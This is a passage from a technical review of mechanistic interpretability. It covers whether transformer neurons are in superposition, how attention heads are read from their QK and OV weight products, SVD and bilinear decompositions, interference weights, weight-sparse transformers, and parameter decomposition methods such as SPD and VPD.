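They read an output direction with a tool called the J-lens, which translates the direction into words that the model becomes more likely to produce. The J-lens does this by estimating how a small change at one layer affects the model's later output and averaging this effect over many token positions.

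Superposition has a harder time explaining this result than explaining sparsity, because w never changes. A neuron shared by two unrelated features would write part of both whenever either one was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. If each neuron were shared by just two or three unrelated features, the lens should often show the mixture.

If each neuron carried dozens of features, though, w would be a sum of many faint contributions, and its readout might contain no recognisable concepts. A search for cases with two clear concepts would miss these cases, so the number of neuron outputs with no clear readout matters as much as the 1%. The lens is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and propose an improved version that mostly discards them.

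Shone and Dunlap answer two other old objections to reading neurons directly. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it much easier to relate neurons in different layers. They also found that the neurons that must be changed to make a model get a fact wrong generally stood for concepts related to that fact. There are usually many such neurons, which had suggested that facts are spread across the network in an unreadable way.

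### More facts than neurons

The most detailed early reply to Cammarata came from Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who has published on dictionaries and calls himself somewhat sceptical of them. He accepts that neurons are probably more monosemantic than researchers believed, and he likes recursive generalization as an explanation of why related concepts share neurons. But he still thinks superposition is more likely true than not, and he expects that neurons alone won't be enough to understand language models.

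Heimersheim's main reason is that language models seem to perform more separate computations than they have neurons. He made this argument earlier in *StefanHex's Shortform*. A model has learned many facts about people called Michael, and it can't load all of them into the vector for "Michael". To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to detect the combination of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" and retrieve "basketball". Each such fact needs something like an AND gate, and there are more facts than neurons to implement them. The known solution is computation in superposition, in which many gates share the same neurons. This is a stronger claim than that models store many features as overlapping directions, and Heimersheim insists on distinguishing the two.

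How much this proves depends on whether every fact needs its own gate. Facts have a lot in common, so a moderate number of readable neurons could combine to give a large number of answers. For example, a neuron for basketball can help with every basketball player, and one for American athletes can help with many of the same people. The fellowship study's finding about facts is consistent with this. Combining neurons this way would work less well for arbitrary details with no pattern behind them, such as phone numbers, so experiments on those would test the two views better than experiments on famous athletes.

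Heimersheim also worries that the texts which activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. He objects to the compression experiments because many of them shrink a layer to as few as 10 neurons, where he would not expect superposition to work well. The overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.32 in 10 dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096, so interference is far worse in a tiny layer. This objection seems right for computation but is less convincing for storage, since the toy networks of 2022 stored five features in two dimensions once the features were rare enough.

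A commenter on Heimersheim's post questions whether "monosemantic" means anything definite. Researchers once described an image neuron as responding to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If it turns out to detect V shapes, they call it monosemantic because people have a word for V shapes, even though the neuron has not changed. "Front of a thing with two circles above a line" could have served as a single category all along. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining a neuron's jobs through its circuits, but a person or a language model still has to decide how finely to divide those jobs.

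testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. People want interpretability largely in order to anticipate strange behaviour, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may not be so on unusual text. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause glitches and on jailbreaks. These would also be a good test of weak activations, which might matter more when nothing in the text matches a neuron's main job.

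### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model that is using its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Much of the dispute over superposition instead treats it as something that a whole network either has or lacks.

She argues that if features overlapped everywhere, interference would build up from layer to layer, and she thinks the machinery to correct the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. The pressure to compress is also much greater in the residual stream than among the neurons. Finally, she cites a method that splits MLP weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the MLP computed in superposition.

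This position fits the published evidence better than either extreme. It allows for neurons with one dominant function and a readable output, and for the dictionaries' success on the residual stream, which has no neurons to read. But it conflicts with Heimersheim's argument about facts, and Linsefors has to explain how a model can store more facts than it has neurons without the facts sharing neurons in this way.

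If she is right, neurons could replace dictionaries for describing what an MLP layer does, but not for listing everything the residual stream contains at a given point. Overlap in the stream would also create interference weights even between neurons with clear functions, so anyone studying how neurons connect would still have to work out which connections the model uses.

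## Reading attention and MLP weights

Knowing what individual neurons do does not explain how they and the attention heads work together. Those connections are in the weights, which are the same for every input, so a description of the weights would also apply to texts nobody has tried. A description based on activations covers only the texts researchers ran. The arithmetic of attention heads is simple enough to read directly from the weights. MLP layers are harder to read because of their nonlinear function, and superposition makes both harder to interpret.

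### The two products that describe a head

An attention head has four weight matrices. Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at position i. From it the head computes three shorter vectors: a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ. The inner product of the query at position i and the key at an earlier position j gives a score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

After a fixed rescaling, a softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive numbers Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head averages the values in these proportions and multiplies the result by its output matrix:

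output at i = W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

An attention head's four weight matrices act only in pairs. The query-key (QK) product W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) product W_O W_V determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of reading heads in 2021. The products are easier to interpret than the separate matrices because doubling W_Q and halving W_K, for example, changes both matrices but leaves their product and the attention scores the same.

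The products still act on stream vectors, whose individual entries mean nothing. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, though, a head reads little more than token embeddings. Adding the embedding matrix W_E and the output matrix W_U then gives two tables about tokens:

- W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) W_E gives the score between each current token and each earlier token.
- W_U (W_O W_V) W_E gives the effect of attending to each earlier token on the score of each possible next token.

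The tables can reveal errors that would be baffling if we saw only the model's outputs. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the head attends to "keep", and its OV table raises both "mind" and "bay". That table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind.

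With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. One way to summarise an OV table is to check whether it copies, meaning that it raises the score of whatever token the head attends to. A copying table should map many combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, while a random table would have about as many negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. Mostly positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

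### An induction head, step by step

In a model with two attention layers, heads can also build on one another. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, and the current token is "D" again. Two heads together predict "urs":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next one. The stream at "urs" now includes a record that the preceding token was "D".
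2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from the records of preceding tokens. The key at "urs" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV product copies "urs" and raises its score as the next token.

The match in step 2 depends on weights from both heads. If QK₂ is the induction head's QK product and OV₁ is the previous-token head's OV product, the relevant table is

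W_Eᵀ (QK₂) (OV₁) W_E

The induction head's QK table, computed through the previous-token head, scores each current token against each token that the previous-token head recorded. The score should be high where the two tokens are the same. The induction head's own OV table should be a copying table. Elhage and colleagues checked both tables in a two-layer model and found that all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both, more so than the other heads.

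They could also find the cooperating heads from the weights alone. If the second head reads from the directions the first writes to, the product QK₂ OV₁ is larger, relative to its two factors, than it would be for random matrices of the same shape. Only one first-layer head in their model combined noticeably with second-layer heads, and only through those heads' keys.

The account was tested by running the model on a random series of tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow others don't help with such a series, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Large models contain many induction heads built from the same parts.

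Most parts of a large model are harder to read from the weights. Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In a deep model, a head's input also includes the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, so tables based on token embeddings capture only a small part of it.

### Splitting a matrix by singular values

Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a shorter summary than a table of tokens. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

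W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along one direction q and writes along one direction p, with strength σ. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the writing directions, and the pieces are ordered by strength. If a head's keys and values have 64 entries, its OV product has at most 64 pieces.

In a 2022 LessWrong post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture multiplied the singular directions of OV products and MLP matrices in GPT-2 models by the model's output matrix and looked at which tokens scored highest. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, a single direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. They labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, which took about six hours. They considered 70 to 80% of the strongest directions in later layers interpretable, but most in the first few layers were not. Random matrices gave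 no meaningful token lists.

They also tested whether the pieces affect the model's output. Subtracting the piece for "fire" from the head's weights lowered the probability of "fire" on a suitable prompt much more than subtracting other pieces did. But removing a single piece rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

A list of related words is weaker evidence of a computation than it looks. A commenter on the study pointed out that SVD also finds meaningful groups of words in a table of which words occur in which documents, even though the table doesn't compute anything. SVD also ranks pieces by their effect on arbitrary inputs, including inputs that never occur. When two singular values are equal, the pieces aren't unique. For example, any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition of the 2×2 identity matrix.

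The main problem with SVD is that its directions must be perpendicular, so, like principal component analysis, it cannot list features in superposition. More recent decompositions drop this requirement and choose pieces by the effect of ablating them.

SVD is still popular because it is fast and needs no training. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations within one head or MLP layer. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes reading MLP weights with SVD to avoid the approximation errors of sparse dictionaries. Working on the original weights avoids those errors, but it doesn't show that the singular directions are the ones the model uses.

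### MLP layers without the obstacle

SVD splits an MLP layer's input and output matrices separately, but the nonlinear function sits between them. Bilinear MLPs avoid this problem by changing the layer. A bilinear neuron is one of the gated neurons described earlier without the SiLU function:

a = (g · x) × (u · x)

Choose an output direction r, such as the direction that raises the score of one token. If neuron k writes along wₖ, the whole layer's contribution along r is

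Σₖ (r · wₖ)(gₖ · x)(uₖ · x) = xᵀBx, where B = Σₖ (r · wₖ) gₖuₖᵀ

Averaging B with its transpose leaves this contribution unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

contribution along r = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

The equation is exact for every input and uses only the weights. For instance, a single neuron that multiplies the first two entries of x computes

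x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so it responds positively when the entries agree in sign and negatively when they differ.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) found that a few eigenvectors often account for most of what a bilinear layer does. In language models, bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers and only slightly worse than the gated layers now in common use. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that noise and weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) during training made the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

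However, an exact decomposition can still be unreadable. A researcher has to choose the output direction r. The eigenvectors are also perpendicular, so superposition limits them in the same way it limits singular vectors. For language models, Pearce and colleagues took both the input and output directions from sparse dictionaries. The method also applies only to models trained with bilinear layers, which excludes nearly all the models people use.

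### Why known features are not enough

Researchers can compare a dictionary's candidate features with the model's weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's encoder direction by the token embeddings to see which tokens tend to switch it on, and its decoder direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. The decoder comparison gave a coherent group of tokens for 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B, though these percentages depend on cutoffs the researchers set by inspection. In at least 88% of pairs at every layer tested, ablating a latent with a coherent group moved the score of its top token more than ablating a comparable latent without one did.

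Most latents don't have such a simple relation to tokens, so a description of what they do has to include their connections to other latents, neurons and heads. Superposition makes these connections hard to read even if the features are correct.

Take the three directions 120 degrees apart from the start of this report, and suppose that each feature should affect only a later neuron that detects it. The virtual weight from the second feature to the first neuron is the inner product

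w₂ · w₁ = (−½)(1) + (√3/2)(0) = −0.5

All nine virtual weights follow in the same way:

| | Neuron for feature 1 | Neuron for feature 2 | Neuron for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "legal text", someone reading this table would conclude that legal text suppresses the dog detector. The task doesn't require this suppression, and the −0.5 only does harm, by weakening the detector's reading when a dog appears in legal text.

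Choosing different directions would not eliminate the unwanted weights. A three-by-three table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere has rank three, but virtual weights that pass through two dimensions form a table of rank at most two. For three directions of length one in a plane, the squares of the six unwanted weights sum to at least 1.5, and the triangle achieves this minimum.

Olah and colleagues considered two ways to define interference weights. One compares each virtual weight with the weight that a model with room for every feature would have learned. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make predictions worse. In one of their toy models, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones could not separate them.

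It is also unclear whether researchers can ignore interference weights once they find them. These weights are real connections and may contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Olah and colleagues thought interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than other weights, but were not fully convinced.

### Interference in a trained transformer

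*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, was the first study to identify individual interference weights in a trained transformer by measuring their effect on its loss. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, and added the transcoder's error back so that the outputs stayed the same. They then multiplied out the connections between input tokens, positions, latents and output tokens, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the original number of parameters.

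They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the model's probability for the output token. Suppose the source is a token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text. A weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of 10% has an effectiveness of 0.00018. A weight of 4 to a continuation with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000000008, because the model would almost never produce that token anyway.

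Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when researchers remove the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it. This is the more direct test for interference, but a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to determine which effect is larger.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in a capitalised title, where the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse, although it does little damage because other parts of the model suppress "utions" so well. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both sensible continuations.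 The direct path from "IN" to the output doesn't involve the transcoder, so the example can't be an artefact of a poor dictionary.

Large weights are sometimes informative. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to parts of Chinese characters. But for a latent that fires on line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from token positions, and a second route through attention cancelled most of their effect. This latent's behaviour made sense only after sorting by effectiveness, which showed that attention turns it on in the right kind of code and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off at those tokens.

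In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. On these estimates, slightly more than half of the virtual weights are interference, though many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample was only about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. The weights with the largest effects were all helpful.

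The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss, from 3.38 |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing weights by size instead did far worse. But even after removing 70%, about 99 million weights remain, over thirty times as many as the original parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, damaged the model badly. Ranking weights by helpfulness might do better. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total benefit. But finding them would mean measuring every weight, and removing many at once could have effects that the separate measurements miss.

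Removing interference is therefore not enough to make even this one-layer model readable. Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units more than the scoring. If the model treats all French word endings alike, for example, listing a separate weight for every token turns one simple rule into thousands of numbers. They also acknowledge that some of the transcoder's latents were polysemantic and that the attention heads probably were too.

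### Training a transformer with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a model to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many directions, which discourages superposition.

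They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

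The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. In this head, the QK and OV products reduce to one readable number each. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit.

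Researchers predicted a failure from the structure of a circuit that closes nested lists. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The circuit should therefore treat long nested lists as flat, and the full model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it misjudge the depth. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that studying sparse models can reveal something about how ordinary ones work.

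Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but a higher loss. Larger models improve both circuit size and loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this approach to produce a frontier model.

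A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. Freezing the other parts at their average values shows that the circuit can do the task, but the intact model may do it partly in another way. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori (2026), which found that small, readable circuits in such models could be unfaithful to the models' computation. Gao and colleagues themselves call for stricter tests.

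In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short rule can predict where a single weight matters across ordinary text, rather than on tasks they chose. They removed one weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as short programs.

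To test a rule, they restored a removed weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. A rule passed if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, the second recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009, the other positions recover 10%, so the rule meets both recovery thresholds.

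| Model | Weights passing on the text used to write the rule | Weights passing reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers. Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The drop between the columns shows how easily a language model can find a rule that fits one sample of text, especially for dense models. Using other language models to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the ranking of the four models.

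Most of the rules were simple, such as checking whether the current token is on a short list. In one neuron that fires on numbers, separate input weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some may need rules about meaning or distant context, which the short programs could not express well. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

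To interpret existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. They found the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model.

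## Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

Like SVD, parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. But their directions need not be perpendicular, and their number, C, can exceed the matrix's rank:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the input along v_c and writes along u_c. Every matrix has infinitely many decompositions into rank-one subcomponents, so researchers train for one in which only a few subcomponents matter on any given input.

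The earlier example of three features in a plane shows why extra subcomponents help. The matrix that stores the features has w₁, w₂ and w₃ as its columns, so its output is

(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃))

The weight matrix has rank two, so SVD splits it into two rank-one pieces. In one valid split, each piece produces one entry of the output, and neither piece matches a feature. A parameter decomposition can use three subcomponents, one per column. The first reads only x₁ and writes only along w₁. When only the first feature is present, the other two subcomponents read zero, so removing them doesn't change the output.

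### From gradients to random ablation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component was a full set of weights for the network. Training pushed the components to have low rank and to sum to the original weights. On each input, APD used gradients to estimate how important each component was, kept the k most important, and trained their sum to give the network's original output.

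APD was impractical beyond toy models because each component took as much memory as the whole network and researchers had to guess k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, add that gradients often estimate importance poorly and that APD's components were about 10% too small, much like the shrunken activations of early SAEs.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits individual weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents, which takes far less compute, and measures importance by ablation. For every subcomponent and input, a small extra network predicts a number g between 0 and 1, called the causal importance. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole subcomponent on that input, while 0 means that removing some or all of it should not change the output.

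Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask m between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

If g is 0.2, the mask can fall anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and if g is 1, the mask is always 1. One loss penalises any difference between the network's outputs with W′ and with W, and a second version of it masks one layer at a time, which is less noisy. A third loss penalises high values of g, because training could otherwise set every g to 1, making the predictions useless. A fourth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high g only if removing it would change the network's outputs, and nobody has to choose k.

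SPD recovered the known answer almost perfectly on the 2022 toy models of superposition. Its subcomponents matched the true columns in direction to three decimal places and in length to within about 1%, both with five features in two dimensions and with forty in ten.

A harder toy network had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one per function, each connected to many neurons. So the method can find more computations than there are neurons, at least when they are known to exist. In the matrix applied to the neurons' outputs, SPD found 50 subcomponents that always act together, whereas APD had split the same matrix into about 100 pieces, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know beforehand which answer was right, but they argue for SPD's because it reproduces the network's computation more closely. They attribute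 APD's result to a badly chosen k.

SPD's result also depended on the strength of the penalty on g. When the penalty was too strong, SPD split the output matrix into about 100 pieces as well. This is a little worrying, because on a real model there would be no list of 100 functions to compare the result with.

### Removable in any combination

Suppose two subcomponents, A and B, contribute +3 and −3 to the same output.

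| A | B | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 |
| kept | removed | +3 |
| removed | kept | −3 |

Removing both A and B changes nothing, so both would count as unneeded in a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once. Removing only one changes the output by 3, so both count as causally important under the stricter rule used here. Marking only A as important would not be enough, because B could still be removed on its own, which would change the output.

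A pair can be important even when its net effect is zero, because explanations of different inputs should fit together. Suppose we explain one text without A or B, and another with A but not B. If we combine the two explanations by keeping every subcomponent that either one needs, we keep A and drop B, and the output on the first text is wrong by 3. This can't happen if unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination.

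The same rule discourages feature splitting. Take a matrix that passes two-dimensional vectors through unchanged, and suppose its inputs always lie along one of four directions, 45 degrees apart. Two subcomponents, one horizontal and one vertical, are enough, but diagonal inputs need both. A decomposition could instead use four subcomponents, each reading and writing along one of the four directions, so that every input needs only one. A sparse dictionary could use this solution, because its encoder can switch off the other three latents.

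Parameter decomposition rejects these four subcomponents. On the input (1, 0), the horizontal subcomponent correctly writes (1, 0), but the two diagonal ones also read part of the input and write (½, ½) and (½, −½). The output is then (2, 0) if the masks leave both diagonal subcomponents on, and (1½, ½) or (1½, −½) if they leave only one on. Both cases raise the loss, because the output should be (1, 0). The four subcomponents also sum to twice the original matrix.

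Bushnaq and colleagues tested a case like this by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of a toy network. In the two-dimensional version, SPD used two of the 20 available subcomponents.

### Worst-case ablation and the five losses

Random masking seldom removes the most damaging combination of subcomponents. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents affect an output, half adding 1 and half subtracting 1. Under random masks, their total effect is typically about 3 away from zero, but removing exactly the 50 negative ones makes it 50.

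Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that this gap matters in practice. When they trained with random masks only, some masks made the decomposed model worse than random guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the most harmful masks, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

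The same arithmetic shows how a worst-case test can be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive circuits each contribute a little interference, and most of it cancels. If an optimiser could choose new masks for every text, it could always remove the half that cancels the rest, and every circuit would look important. VPD's optimiser therefore keeps its masks from one batch of text to the next during training, adjusting them slightly each time. For evaluation, it has to find one set of masks that does damage across a whole batch.

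VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most harmful masks the optimiser finds | Makes unneeded subcomponents removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Keeps average accuracy up and stops training from stalling early |
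| Importance minimality | High causal importance | Keeps the number of needed subcomponents small |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important often, at a rising rate | Separates unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent |
| Leftover penalty | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Keeps the decomposition true to the weights |

The frequency loss is needed because a rank-one subcomponent can contain more than one mechanism. If two mechanisms write in the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Suppose each mechanism is needed on 500 tokens in a batch, never both at once. The importance loss is the same for one merged subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens as for two separate ones needed on 500 each. The frequency loss multiplies each count by roughly its logarithm to base two, which gives about 9,970 for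 the merged subcomponent and 8,970 for the pair, so separating the mechanisms lowers the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of such merging, with some subcomponents doing unrelated jobs depending on whether their reading was positive or negative, much like the two poles of a neuron.

### A test on a small language model

They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its token embeddings. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were in use by the paper's first definition, an average causal importance above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 had a causal importance above zero, an average of fewer than nine per matrix. The matrices have a rank of up to 768.

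How well these subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had reached the same loss. A figure of 12% is low, but the GPT-4 dictionary did no better, even though it replaced the activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough, because the models differ greatly in size and the two figures come from different kinds of training curve.

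The adversarial results are much worse. The paper measures how far the output probabilities move from the original model's (their KL divergence) when the optimiser has more steps to search for harmful masks:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than that, even though the optimiser has fully removed only subcomponents labelled as unneeded, so those labels can't be literally true.

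Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness isn't the right goal, for the reason given above, and that a decomposition only needs to survive the ablations researchers would realistically make. Nobody would choose by chance the masks that an optimiser took 160 steps to find. This is a reasonable defence of using VPD for a particular edit or experiment. It is less convincing as a defence of combining explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model, which the strict rule was meant to allow. They admit they don't know how much robustness such an account would require.

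The counts also bear on the dispute over superposition in MLP layers. Linsefors, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that MLP neurons are in superposition. The model has 12,288 neurons, more than the number of subcomponents in use in all 24 matrices. In the second of its four layers, only 462 subcomponents are in use in the MLP matrices, against 3,072 neurons. If the layer were computing far more functions than it has neurons, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons, which is what SPD found in the toy network with 100 functions. But the needed subcomponents recover only about 12% of the model's training compute. Much of what is missing could be rare facts, which Heimersheim expects to find in superposition.

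### The comparison with transcoders

The paper also compares VPD with transcoders and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model, with all four MLP layers replaced at once. VPD raised the loss less at equal sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active parameters.

The contest was uneven, though, because VPD trains on the model's final output and these transcoders had trained only to copy each layer's activations. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. With all four layers replaced, each transcoder can receive either the original model's residual stream or one that contains the errors of the transcoders before it. The best transcoders beat VPD under the condition they had trained for and failed badly under the other:

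| Method | Rise in loss, condition used in training | Rise in loss, other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on a stream with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD has no single training condition, so its range applies to both columns. The transcoders trained on a stream with errors had apparently learned to correct for one another's errors, which the original MLP layers do not need to do. Transcoders trained separately for each layer were more stable, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted one at a time and by 0.56 to 0.99 when inserted all together. These results therefore support VPD for its stability, which is some evidence of faithfulness, rather than for its accuracy.

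VPD scored about as well on intruder detection as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the output, but only when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. That cutoff seems fair because it raises the loss very little, from 2.94 to 2.95.

The results on splitting are stronger. When VPD was run with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Here, a subcomponent counts as in use if it activates at least once per million tokens. Between transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

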